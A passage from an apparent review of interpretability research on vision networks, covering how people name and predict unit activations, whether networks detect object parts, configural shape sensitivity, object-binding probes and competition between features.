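People can also try to predict a unit's activation without putting its meaning into words. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. The participants then chose which of two new images they thought would activate the unit more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

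The oldest of the nine networks was GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. Some of the others had up to 13 times as many weights, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about a million. None of them was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were slightly harder to predict.

The 80% figure overstates how well people understand the units, because the two new images were among the most and least activating in the whole collection. When the researchers used less extreme images, people did much worse. Someone who can tell which images activate a unit most and which activate it least may not know how it responds to the images in between, which are the majority.

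A follow-up paper, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), replaced the participants with a program that compares how similar images look. Suppose one new image has an average similarity of 0.6 to the activating set and 0.3 to the other set, a difference of 0.3. A second new image has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5, a difference of −0.1. The program favours the image with the larger difference, here the first, and is more confident when the two differences are further apart.

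The program's scores for individual units correlated at 0.80 with people's scores. Because the human scores are noisy, even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to pick units that people should find especially easy or hard, and results from 236 new participants matched these predictions. The researchers then used the program to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. Each network's average score was between 0.80 and 0.91, and networks that classified images more accurately tended to score lower.

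GoogLeNet ranked first among the 835 networks. Much of the best evidence for nameable features, including the curve detectors, comes from this one network, so it may overstate how nameable features are in networks generally.

The program uses no words, yet it does well and poorly on the same units as people do. This suggests that people probably rely heavily on overall resemblance in this task. If so, they can pass a version of the third test without a label, and their success is only indirect evidence that a unit has a name.

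### The same label for different dimensions

Labels can also look right on every image people check and still be wrong. The clearest case comes from *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025), in which people and a network did the same task. On each trial, a person picked the odd one out from photographs of three objects. The study used 4.7 million of these human choices, covering 1,854 objects.

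The network was VGG-16 again, this time trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. It can't pick an odd one out by itself, so the researchers simulated its choices from the activations of the 4,096 units in its second-to-last layer. They measured the similarity of two images by multiplying their activations unit by unit and adding the results. With only two units, a duck might have activations of (3, 1), a goose (2, 1) and a bicycle (0, 2). The similarity of duck and goose is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and the bicycle has a similarity of 2 to each bird, so the bicycle is the odd one out. The researchers simulated 20 million choices this way, using 24,102 photographs of the same objects.

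They then looked for a short list of numbers for each image that would predict the choices. The numbers could not be negative, and most had to be close to zero. Each place in the list is a dimension, such as how round an object is or how closely it relates to food. The researchers started with 150 dimensions and dropped those that weren't needed, which left 68 for people and 70 for the network. Results can vary from run to run, as they do with sparse autoencoders, so they trained 32 versions and kept the most reproducible one. The final lists accounted for about 83% of the variation in image similarity for people and 84% for the network.

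Twelve people looked at 30 images for each of the network's dimensions and wrote up to five labels. Many dimensions seemed easy to name, with labels such as "green", "round" and "technology". Two raters then judged whether each dimension was mainly visual (about how things look), mainly semantic (about what they are), a mixture of both, or unclear. The raters worked in the researchers' laboratory but didn't know which dimensions came from people and which from the network. They agreed 82% of the time, and a third rater settled the rest.

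Only five of the 68 human dimensions and six of the 70 network dimensions were unclear. But the human dimensions were mostly semantic, with a few mixtures, while far more of the network's were visual or mixed. The raters found the same visual bias in four other networks. It was smaller but still present in CLIP, which learns to match images with captions.

Mahner and colleagues checked the labels of the network's dimensions in three ways. They made heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to a dimension, used an image generator to produce pictures with very high values on it, and edited the colour, shape or background of some photographs to see whether the right dimensions rose or fell. The results largely agreed with the labels, and a researcher could reasonably have accepted them without further checks.

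But when they compared the network's dimensions directly with people's, the labels looked much less certain. The best-matched pairs of dimensions had a correlation of 0.80, and the other pairs had lower correlations. One well-matched pair seemed to be about animals. The human dimension was consistently high for animals, but the network's was very low for some animals and high for cages, mesh and various natural objects. Another pair seemed to be about string, but the network's dimension was also high for things that weren't like string at all. It may have been responding to anything thin and curvy.

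The earlier checks mostly missed this because they focused on images with high values on the dimension, where the label looked right. Finding animals with low values requires a separate way to identify images of animals, which the human dimension provided. So "animal" easily passes the first test but fails the third, at least as a description of the whole dimension.

The differences also affected choices. The researchers removed one dimension at a time and measured how much the probability of each choice changed. People and the network often picked the same odd one out but relied on different dimensions.

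The task measures which objects people judge to be similar, so it doesn't show that people recognise objects by meaning and networks by appearance. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people may also rely on visual properties when they recognise an object at a glance. The "animal" label fails however people recognise objects, because cages aren't animals.

### Which features people can name

VGG-16 is an old network, and some of the same researchers have since studied many others. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision networks and measured how consistently each dimension appeared in the other networks. They then asked online participants to classify 1,059 representative dimensions as semantic, visual, both or neither.

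| | Dimensions least shared between networks | Dimensions most shared between networks |
|---|---|---|
| "Neither" semantic nor visual | 78% | 4% |
| Semantic, or both semantic and visual | – | 80% |

People could interpret nearly all the dimensions that many networks shared, but very few of those found in only one network. The unshared dimensions were not just noise, since they contributed about as much to a network's similarities between images as the shared ones did. Describing a network using only its named features therefore leaves out much of what it represents.

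In the study, a typical rater chose the majority's answer 67% of the time, with only four answers to choose from. Agreement would presumably be lower if raters could use their own words. The method also can't recover features in superposition, so some of the dimensions that made no sense to raters might be mixtures of features that would make sense to them.

### Features that nobody had a word for

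Some features seem nameless only because nobody has needed a word for them before. For example, some units in InceptionV1 detect fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes unexpectedly finding 15 of these units in one early layer. The photographs that activate them most include the feathers on a hummingbird's head against a blurred background, the lattice of a microphone, and the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen. A person who saw only a few of these photographs might label the units "feathers" or "the edge of an object".

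To test a better description, the researchers made artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They rotated the images and varied the difference between the patterns. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered the full circle. They also responded where the level of detail changed but no object ended, so the label "edge of an object" was wrong.

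The weights supported the new description as well. Two groups of units in earlier layers feed all the detectors, one responding to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones. The fine group excites each detector on one side and inhibits it on the other, and the coarse group does the reverse. The detectors also sit at about the same depth in different networks, roughly a third of the way through.

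The label "high-low frequency detector" passes the fourth test, because changing the level of detail on one side changes the activation. It would probably fail the second, since few people would come up with that phrase on their own. A label can therefore pass a later test without passing every earlier one. People can agree on a bad label because it is the nearest common word, and a specialist may have to invent a good one.

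Some features of the vision transformer DINOv2 are harder to describe. Fel, Wang and colleagues looked at which directions in its dictionary mattered most for recognising particular kinds of object. For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important directions was active almost everywhere in the image except on the animal. They call these directions "Elsewhere" concepts.

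Such a direction represents something like "there is a rabbit in this picture, but not here", for which English has no word. When the researchers masked the rabbit and left the background alone, the activation vanished, so the direction doesn't represent grass or background in general. Yet people looking at a map of where it is active would probably agree to label it "background", and they could use that label to predict which patches of a new rabbit photograph would activate it.

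This may seem less strange because a vision transformer mixes information between patches, so a patch of grass can carry information about a rabbit on the other side of the picture. But it means a map of where a feature is active can't be trusted to show what the feature is about. Fel, Wang and colleagues illustrate the pattern with only a few classes, so it isn't clear how many other classes show it.

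Hundreds of other directions in DINOv2 are active only in the network's registers, which are extra lists of numbers that it updates alongside those for the image patches. These directions seem to represent properties of the whole picture, such as its lighting, motion blur or artistic style. Many of them are easy to name, but network dissection can't find the names because it compares regions of the image, and a property like motion blur has no particular region.

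### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes that researchers coin words for the concepts they find in networks. Its premise is that human and machine concepts differ, even where they seem to match. One example is a unit in a language model that OpenAI researchers called the "sentiment neuron", because its activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

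They think a useful word has to be neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would hardly ever come up, and a word like "thing" conveys almost nothing. People also have to be able to learn the new concept. They cite work in which researchers extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

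One objection is that existing words are enough, since people can always describe a new concept at greater length. Hewitt and colleagues agree that this may be possible but think it would be hopelessly clumsy, like describing a house each time instead of using the word "house". Another objection is that networks will share human concepts as they improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that networks that surpass people will, if anything, have more concepts that people lack.

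In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could explain such words itself. They added a new word to Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and adjusted only the list of numbers that represents it, until using the word in a request produced a particular kind of answer, such as a flattering or very short one. Then they asked the model what the word meant.

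To check the model's description, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much of the effect remained. If answers normally have 43 sentences and the training examples have one, a description that brings the average down to 22 closes half the gap. Across seven concepts, the new words closed 92% of the gap on average, and the model's longer descriptions closed 83%. Some descriptions fell far below that average, such as the one for a word that made the model use "like" more often, which closed only 32%. One-word synonyms did much worse, at 25% for the first one the model offered.

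One of those synonyms was "lack", for the word that produced single-sentence answers. The request "give me a lack answer" makes no sense to a person, but it cut Gemma's answers from about 43 sentences to 16 and also shortened those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model. So a label can pass a test of its effect on a model and still mean nothing to a person. These figures are for words that researchers trained for a known purpose. The error rate could well be higher for naming features that nobody planned, such as those in an image network.

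Coining words also addresses a more basic worry, that a label may reflect the labeller more than the network. Researchers hope to find concepts like their own, and Hewitt and colleagues consider this one of the field's main problems. Agreement between labellers does little to guard against it, because they share a language and tend to notice the same things. Twelve people shown pictures of caged animals may all write "animal", even if the network is responding to the cages.

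A new word such as "Sentiment_M" may stop people from assuming too much, but it is only a placeholder until researchers work out what it refers to and explain it in existing words. Experiments that change the image are a better safeguard, because researchers can remove a rabbit and measure whether the activation changes. The labeller's assumptions still affect which experiments people think of, since a researcher would try recolouring the duck's bill only after suspecting that colour mattered.

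The worry applies especially to the duck-rabbit, because researchers usually label features using photographs and the figure is a line drawing. A feature accurately labeled "rabbit's ear" on photographs may depend on fur, which the drawing barely has, or may respond to any pair of long shapes. If the feature is active on the duck-rabbit, researchers still have to check that the label holds for drawings before concluding that the network has detected an ear.

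## Whether network features match the parts people see

A network could have a feature that is active on every rabbit's ear and nothing else, and still represent rabbits very differently from the way people do. People also notice that the ears are on top of the head, and they see the ears and the tail as belonging to one animal. So a comparison with human vision has to test whether networks detect the same parts as people, are sensitive to how those parts are arranged, and group image regions into the same objects. Recent networks do much better than older ones on arrangement and grouping, but the evidence about parts is older and harder to interpret.

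### Counting part detectors in AlexNet

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) counted the part detectors in AlexNet, the convolutional network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. Earlier papers had suggested, mostly from a few images, that such networks detect parts. The three researchers used photographs in which people had marked 105 parts, such as a horse's ear or a bicycle's wheel, on 16 kinds of object. They focused on the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

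The researchers did several things to help the network's units match the parts. They cropped each photograph to the object, used photographs from the network's own training set, and fitted a correction that turned each unit's peak activation into a box of the right size and position. They also searched for the combination of units that best detected each part, since one unit might respond to wheels seen from the side and another to wheels seen at an angle.

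To score a detector, they ranked its detections from strongest to weakest. For each correct detection, they calculated the share of detections up to that point that were correct. They then averaged these shares over every instance of the part, counting missed instances as zero. Of the 105 parts, 34 had a detector that met the 30% cut-off, which they considered generous.

In a second experiment, two annotators looked at the ten strongest activations of each unit for each kind of object. If at least seven of the ten highlighted regions covered the same thing, the annotator named it. By this test, 59 of the 105 parts marked in the photographs had a detector, and so did 29 unmarked parts, such as a bicycle's spokes and a bottle's neck.

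The counts differ mainly because the annotators saw only the strongest activations. Suppose the photographs contain 50 ears and a unit makes 100 detections. Its ten strongest detections are all ears, but only ten of the other 90 are, spread evenly through the ranking, so it misses 30 ears. Someone who sees only the top ten would probably call it an ear detector, but its score is only about 26%. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ignored false alarms and counted a part as detected if a combination of units found more than half its instances, 71 of the 105 parts qualified. AlexNet's units therefore respond to many parts, but also to many other things.

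Some of the disagreement was about what counts as a part. Ten parts passed the detection test but not the human one. Four of these were animal torsos, which the annotators preferred to call "belly" or "back", and four were views of vehicles, such as the left side of a bus. Both experiments counted only parts that have names, so they could miss a detector for a part that people see but have no word for.

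### Why wheels do better than ears

The best combination of units scored 72% for a horse's torso and 59% for a cat's head, but 20% for a cat's ear and 7% for a horse's ear. Larger parts generally had better detectors, with a correlation of 0.7 between size and score.

Units that help a network recognize an object also seem more likely to match parts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues switched off one unit at a time and measured how much the network's score for the correct object fell. For a typical kind of object, only nine of the 256 units made a clear difference. Annotators had matched 40% of these influential units to parts, compared with 7% of all units. This may explain why earlier researchers thought part detectors were common, if the units they noticed were the influential ones.

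The researchers also blacked out one part at a time in the photographs. The parts the network needed most tended to have the best detectors. A wheel is a good clue because it is visible in most photographs of bicycles and looks much the same in all of them. By contrast, dogs' torsos vary a lot between breeds, and close-up photographs often leave them out.

Usefulness is hard to separate from size, because blacking out a large part removes more of the object. But bicycle wheels and people's heads take up only about a fifth of the object and still scored around 60%. Scores also varied with the network's task, averaging 18% across the parts for a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and 24% for one trained to detect objects. So these networks seem to learn parts to the extent that the parts help with the task, which gives little reason to expect them to learn the same parts that people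 see.

A unit that matches a part well may do so for only one kind of object. One unit responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. It may have been detecting whatever an object stands on, or three unrelated things.

All these counts come from AlexNet and VGG-16, which are old networks. The counts may be too low even for those networks, because the researchers combined units by pooling their detections rather than adding up their activations. This method would have missed a part that the network represents as a direction in activation space.

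Self-supervised transformers, which learn from images without labels, probably represent parts more clearly. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings that the attention maps of Meta's DINO networks highlight objects and their parts, and that researchers can use the similarity between image patches to divide objects into parts. The separate blocks for rabbits' ears and faces in DINOv3 are consistent with this. But these are examples, and we can't tell from them what proportion of human parts such networks detect.

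### Scrambled silhouettes

Early evidence on arrangement was encouraging. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) found that networks trained on ordinary photographs could explain people's judgements of shape on several standard tests. The networks were also sensitive to the contrasts Biederman used to define geons, such as straight versus curved.

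Later studies were much less favourable. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* reports that networks classified silhouettes better than pictures with misleading internal contours, but still fell far short of people. *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape*, by Baker and James Elder (2022), compares whole animal silhouettes with fragmented ones and "Frankenstein" ones. To make a Frankenstein silhouette, the researchers cut an animal in half horizontally, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the halves. This keeps nearly all the local curves of a bear, for example, but puts its legs in the wrong place relative to its head.

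People recognised the Frankenstein animals less well than the whole ones, while convolutional networks recognised both about equally well. This suggests that the networks used local pieces of outline and made little use of how they fit together. According to YFile, York University's news site, Elder concluded that such networks don't use configural shape perception as people do, and warned that this could be dangerous in real-world applications.

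In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out two weaknesses of the method: flipping half of a symmetrical shape leaves it unchanged, and black silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

A convolutional network can represent the arrangement of parts when its task requires it. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O’Toole (2024) tested two networks trained to identify faces. They either changed the spacing of a face's parts, for example by moving the eyes further apart, or replaced the eyes or mouth with someone else's. Changing the spacing altered the networks' representations more than replacing parts did. The size of this difference depends on how far the researchers moved the eyes, so it doesn't prove that arrangement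 matters more than the parts themselves.

### The same pieces arranged into different animals

Doshi and colleagues devised a stricter test, using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, for example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. The researchers made each pair with an image generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the generator predicted how to make the picture look more like a wolf and how to make the rearranged picture look more like an elephant. The program combined the two predictions before taking the next step.

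There were 72 pairs and nine possible animals. A network got a point for a pair only if it identified both pictures, so the Configural Shape Score is

score = (pairs with both animals correct) / (all pairs)

Guessing gives a score of 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%. A network that ignored the order of the pieces would give the same answer to both pictures in every pair, so it would score zero.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks. Four of them illustrate the range:

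| Network | Training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, a vision transformer | Images with captions | 75% | 78% |
| DINOv2, a vision transformer | Images without labels | 84% | 61% |
| Standard vision transformer | Labelled photographs | 76% | 24% |
| BagNet-33, a convolutional network | Labelled photographs | 61% | 6% |

SigLIP and the standard transformer recognise ordinary photographs about equally well, but SigLIP scores more than three times as high on the pairs. To compare people with the networks, Doshi and colleagues showed them each picture for three quarters of a second, followed by random noise, and asked them to choose from nine icons. The best networks came close to the human score.

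BagNet-33's result helps to rule out the possibility that a network could succeed by using the seams where two pieces meet rather than the whole animal. Each of BagNet-33's units depends on a window of at most 33 pixels, which is wide enough to span the seams, but the model scored only slightly better than guessing.

To find out how the better networks succeed, the researchers restricted the attention between DINOv2's image patches, one layer at a time. Letting each patch receive information only from patches one or two steps away lowered the score sharply, especially in the middle layers. Blocking only the nearby patches had little effect.

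Doshi and colleagues conclude that long-range exchange is both necessary and sufficient. But DINOv2 divides these pictures into 256 patches, and at most 13 of them, including the patch itself, lie within two steps. Restricting exchange to nearby patches therefore blocked at least 243 patches, while restricting it to distant ones blocked at most 13, which might account for some of the difference in their effects. The standard transformer is a useful comparison because the same restriction to nearby patches disrupted it less.

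Another experiment varied how networks represent position. The standard transformer adds information about each patch's absolute position in the image. In some variants, attention depends instead on where two patches are relative to each other. One such variant scored 51% and the standard transformer 24%, although both learned from labelled photographs. This is good evidence that relative position matters.

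The researchers also compared representations layer by layer. In EVA-CLIP, another network trained with captions, two pictures with the same pieces had similar representations in early layers even if they showed different animals. By the last layers, pictures of the same animal had similar representations, and sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, an older convolutional network that scored 17%, pictures with the same pieces were the most similar in every layer.

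Training networks on pictures with misleading textures makes the networks favour shape when shape and texture conflict, but it hardly affected their Configural Shape Score. A network can favour an object's outline over its texture while still using only small pieces of the outline.

Doshi and colleagues think the best networks learn arrangement because their training links small regions to whole images. DINOv2, for instance, learns to produce similar outputs for a small crop of a picture and a much larger view of it. This explanation is plausible, but their comparison used existing networks that also differ in size and training data. *Computational origins of shape perception* offers more direct evidence that experience matters, from experiments that removed different kinds of visual experience from the training data of general-purpose models. In these experiments, the models learned shape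 from seeing varied views linked in time.

The anagrams provide less evidence about parts than about arrangement. The 16 pieces are squares, and their edges don't match the places where people divide an animal into parts. A network could succeed by matching the whole picture to something like a template, without representing a head or a leg. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how networks build objects out of parts.

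### Hidden shapes

Newer networks also do better with bare shapes. *Semantic Apertures* (Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou, 2026) tested eight networks on black shapes with some internal detail, taken from photographs. Choosing from 1,000 categories, ResNet-50 named 32% correctly, DINOv2 55% and SigLIP2, a successor to SigLIP, 65%.

The researchers then made each shape into a clear patch on a fogged mirror, with an unrelated scene visible through it. People could still identify the object from ten options in 70% of a selected set of these pictures. The image encoders scored between 4% and 30% with the same options, where guessing would give 10%. But two vision-language models, gpt-6-luna and gemini-3.8-flash, scored 52% and 79%.

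Low contrast explains much of the encoders' failure. DINOv2's accuracy on the 1,000-category task fell from 54% to 15% when Vadaei and colleagues added fog over a plain grey background, before any competing scene was visible. Their failure is therefore weak evidence that encoders can't use the overall shape. The correct shape also supported the right answer more than a scrambled one did, which suggests that encoders use the overall shape to some extent.

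### Whether two patches belong to one object

Seeing a rabbit also means seeing that its ears and tail belong to the same object. Cognitive scientists call this object binding. Peters and Kriegeskorte argued in 2021 that ordinary feedforward networks, whose signals only run forwards, represented images as "stuff", such as texture, rather than as distinct objects.

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier, called a probe, on a network's activations. Given the activations for two image patches, the probe estimates whether the patches come from the same object.

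A probe's form affects how well it can tell whether two patches belong to the same object. Suppose a network assigns +1 to every patch of one rabbit and −1 to every patch of another. Adding the numbers for two patches gives +2 or −2 if they belong to the same rabbit and 0 if they don't, so no single cut-off on the sum separates the two cases. Multiplying them works, because the product is +1 for the same rabbit and −1 for different ones. With longer lists of numbers, the probe learns a weighted sum of such products. Li and colleagues found that probes of this kind did much better than additive ones.

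For DINOv2, the best probe was right about 90% of the time, compared with 73% for always answering "different". The best probes reached 84% for a transformer trained on labelled photographs, 83% for CLIP, and only 76% for MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of an image. All four are vision transformers, so the design alone doesn't guarantee binding.

A network could pass this test by recognising kinds of object, since two patches of a cat are more likely to belong together than a patch of cat and a patch of chair. To check for this, Li and colleagues made a picture with two identical red cars, a third red car of a different make and a red boat. The middle layers of DINOv2 distinguished even the identical cars from each other. Later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together.

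The researchers also shuffled the information that the probe used among the patches of each image. The score of a program that outlines individual objects from DINOv2's activations then fell from 35% to 28%, even after retraining. Shuffling also raised the error on DINOv2's own training task. Li and colleagues don't claim to have shown that binding improves performance, and the shuffling may have disturbed other information.

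The 90% figure also hides a large effect of distance. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that probes link nearby patches of an object more often than distant ones. The probability of linking two patches that are *d* steps apart roughly follows

P(d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

Here c is the probability at long distances, a is the amount above c at zero distance, and λ is the distance over which this extra amount falls to 37% of its starting value. In one test on DINOv3, λ was about 5.5 patches and c was about 0.43. The probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart.

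The part of the signal that doesn't fade seems to reflect the kind of object more than the individual object. The probes were 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same kind than two of different kinds. The gap was about half as large for a measure based only on patch similarity.

Singal also tested parts. The probe linked a patch on a mug's handle to a patch on its body as readily as it linked two patches on the body. People also see the handle as belonging to the mug, but they see it as a separate unit too. The probe had learned to identify whole objects, so it could hardly have shown whether the network also distinguishes the handle from the rest of the mug.

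### Comparing networks with people's same-object judgements

These studies compared networks with outlines that people had drawn around objects, whereas Adeli and colleagues tested people directly. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) described a model that used the similarity between image patches to predict how attention spreads over an object. The 2026 study compared nine networks on a much larger experiment.

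In the experiment, 72 students looked at the centre of a photograph while two dots flickered on it, one at the centre and one off to the side. They pressed a button to say whether the dots were on the same object. There were 1,020 different trials, made from 255 photographs with four dot positions each. People were right 90% of the time, and their reaction times were used to measure how hard each trial was. They responded fastest when the dots were close together on one object. Greater distance between the dots slowed their responses when both were on the same object but made little difference when they were on different objects.

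Singal's result looks somewhat similar to human vision, since people also find it harder to connect distant points on an object. But people were still usually right, whereas the probe often failed to link distant patches.

For each network, the researchers trained a small program to predict people's average reaction times from the activations at the two dots. They compared its accuracy with how well the reaction times of one half of the participants predicted those of the other half. DINOv3 came closest to this limit but fell short of it, and its predictions reproduced the effects of distance and of being on the same object. Networks trained on labelled photographs did much worse.

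Among the nine networks, those whose patches were more similar within objects than between them also predicted people's reaction times better. To test whether this similarity matters, Adeli and colleagues further trained four networks, which had first learned from labelled photographs, to match DINOv3's similarities between every pair of patches. All four then predicted human reaction times better, and their accuracy at judging whether the dots were on the same object rose by about 8 to 18 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although it relies on copying a network that already groups objects well.

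The ranking of networks depends partly on the method. In Adeli and colleagues' experiment, MAE was right on 81% of trials, compared with 71% or 72% for transformers trained on labelled photographs. In Li and colleagues' experiment, MAE came last. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues tested every layer and reported the best, while Adeli and colleagues used only the final layer. For the transformer trained on labels, the best layer was less than halfway through the network. Such transformers may group patches into objects in early layers and then lose that information in later ones.

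### Prediction and controlled experiments

Some psychologists doubt that this kind of comparison can show that networks see as people do. They argue that researchers should explain experiments that change one factor at a time to test a hypothesis, instead of competing to predict brain activity or behaviour on large sets of images. Many properties occur together in photographs, so a network can make good predictions for the wrong reasons. For example, two patches of one object often have the same texture, so a network that compared only textures could predict many same-object judgements. Adeli and colleagues found that people were also slower when the dots were on parts with different textures, so a better test would vary texture and object boundaries separately.

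Model metamers are another reason for doubt. To make one, researchers record the activations that a photograph produces in one layer of a network, then adjust the pixels of a random-noise image until it produces nearly the same activations. Later layers therefore respond almost identically to the two images. Jenelle Feather and colleagues reported in 2023 that metamers from late layers were often completely unrecognisable to people, which implies that the networks ignore differences that people notice. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, so each network seems to have peculiarities that its task doesn't require. Changes to training made metamers easier to recognise but did not remove the difference between networks and people.

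A feature that is active on rabbits' ears in every photograph might be just as active on an image that looks like noise to people. Such images, called metamers, are a serious problem for claims that network features match the parts people see.

Greater accuracy doesn't reliably make networks more human-like, either. Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that as networks became better at recognising photographs, they became worse at predicting activity in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex. Adeli and colleagues measured something different, people's reaction times, and found that newer networks predict them better. Both findings are compatible with the view that accuracy on photographs is a poor guide to how human-like a network is. In Doshi and colleagues' experiment, two networks with almost the same accuracy differed greatly in their sensitivity to arrangement.

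Defenders of networks as models of vision reply that researchers can change a network's design, training task or data, and that each version is a new hypothesis to test. If ResNet-50 ignores arrangement, that counts against ResNet-50 and similar networks, not against the whole approach. This reply is fair, but the approach would be impossible to refute if researchers simply replaced each network that failed. They need to predict which changes will make a network more like people before making them. The experiments with relative position and with DINOv3's table of similarities come close to this, and they are also the kind of controlled comparison that the critics want.

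The reply works best against the findings about arrangement, because several of the discouraging results concern only older convolutional networks. The 2018 study of silhouettes tested AlexNet and VGG-19. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (Baker, Garrigan and colleagues, 2023) tested AlexNet and ResNet-50 on relations such as whether a dot was inside a closed figure. These results don't justify conclusions about SigLIP or DINOv2. The metamer result is harder to dismiss, because it also held for networks trained without labels.

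People also do more with objects than bind their parts within a single image. Peters and Kriegeskorte describe how people fill in the hidden part of an object and keep track of it when it disappears from view. If a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out a different colour, people may still see it as the same ball. Li and colleagues' probe could connect separate visible pieces of a deer, which is a step in this direction. But a network that processes each image independently cannot keep track of the deer once it is out of sight.

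## Whether rival features inhibit each other inside networks

Suppose a researcher adds a pond to the background of the duck-rabbit, and a network's probability for "rabbit" falls. It is tempting to say that the network's duck features have inhibited its rabbit features, but at least four mechanisms could produce this result:

- Duck units in one layer have negative weights to rabbit units in the next layer.
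- Duck and rabbit units in the same layer lower each other's activations over many time steps, as in the two-unit model of human rivalry.
- The network turns its scores into probabilities that have to add up to 100%, so "rabbit" loses what "duck" gains.
- Duck and rabbit are opposite ends of one direction, so activations that move towards one move away from the other.

One feature inhibits another when it lowers the other's activation, through a negative weight or a connection within the same layer. Two readings can exclude each other just as completely without inhibition, if they share a fixed total of probability or are opposite ends of the same scale.

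### Competition for probability

Most image classifiers end with a softmax, a formula that turns a list of scores into probabilities. With only two categories, it is

P(duck) = e^(duck score) / (e^(duck score) + e^(rabbit score))

If both scores are 2, each animal gets 50%. If the pond raises the duck's score to 3, the duck gets 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4), or 73%, and the rabbit falls to 27%. The rabbit's score is still 2, and the duck's score has no inhibitory connection to it.

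The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 13 and 12 also give 73% and 27%, and so do −4 and −5, so a low probability for "rabbit" doesn't show that the network detected little evidence of a rabbit. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking at the scores themselves, or by giving each category its own yes-or-no output. With the usual formula for such outputs, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), a rabbit score of 2 gives 88% whatever the duck's score is.

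The softmax may still lead to real inhibition, because it affects what the network learns. When a network trains on a photograph of a duck, the standard method pushes the duck's score up and pushes every other score down in proportion to that class's probability. If duck and rabbit both start at 50%, it pushes the rabbit's score down as strongly as it pushes the duck's score up. Training can lower the rabbit's score on photographs of ducks by giving duck features negative weights to that score.

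A sparse autoencoder can also make features appear to inhibit each other. It keeps only a few directions for each patch, so a duck direction can displace a rabbit direction from the autoencoder's code even if the rabbit information in the network's own activations hasn't changed.

Some researchers add competition to a network's inner layers. *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks* (2024) describes a layer that uses a softmax to strengthen the most active unit and suppress its neighbours. Neuroscientists call this lateral inhibition. But competition between units doesn't necessarily make a network more decisive. *ConwayNet* (2026) compares a convolutional network with and without a different kind of lateral inhibition. The strongest alternative to the network's answer scored about 0.00002 without it and 0.00005 with it, and both versions ranked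 the alternatives about equally consistently across training runs.

### Left-facing and right-facing dogs

The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 is the clearest case of rival features inhibiting each other in an ordinary image network. The network has to tell apart about a hundred breeds of dog, so many of its units respond to dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues traced one group of these units across four layers:

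1. The network has separate units for left-facing and right-facing versions of the same thing. For example, a unit for a head joined to a neck responds to the head only on the correct side.
2. Over three layers, each pathway excites its own next stage and inhibits the next stage of the other pathway.
3. Both pathways then excite a further set of units, which respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The weights into these units are offset in different directions for the two pathways, so that the snouts line up at the same point.

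To see what the inhibition does in a toy example, suppose the evidence is 2 for a left-facing head and 1 for a right-facing one, and at each stage each feature passes on its activation minus a quarter of its rival's.

| | Left-facing | Right-facing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 |
| After one stage | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| After two stages | 1.63 | 0.06 |
| After three stages | 1.61 | 0 |

The pathway with twice as much evidence has completely suppressed the other. If the evidence is 2 for both, each pathway ends at 0.84, and a unit that adds them gets 1.69, less than the 2 it would get from a left-facing head alone. Olah and colleagues similarly note that the real circuit behaves a little like "exclusive or", a logical operation that gives "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

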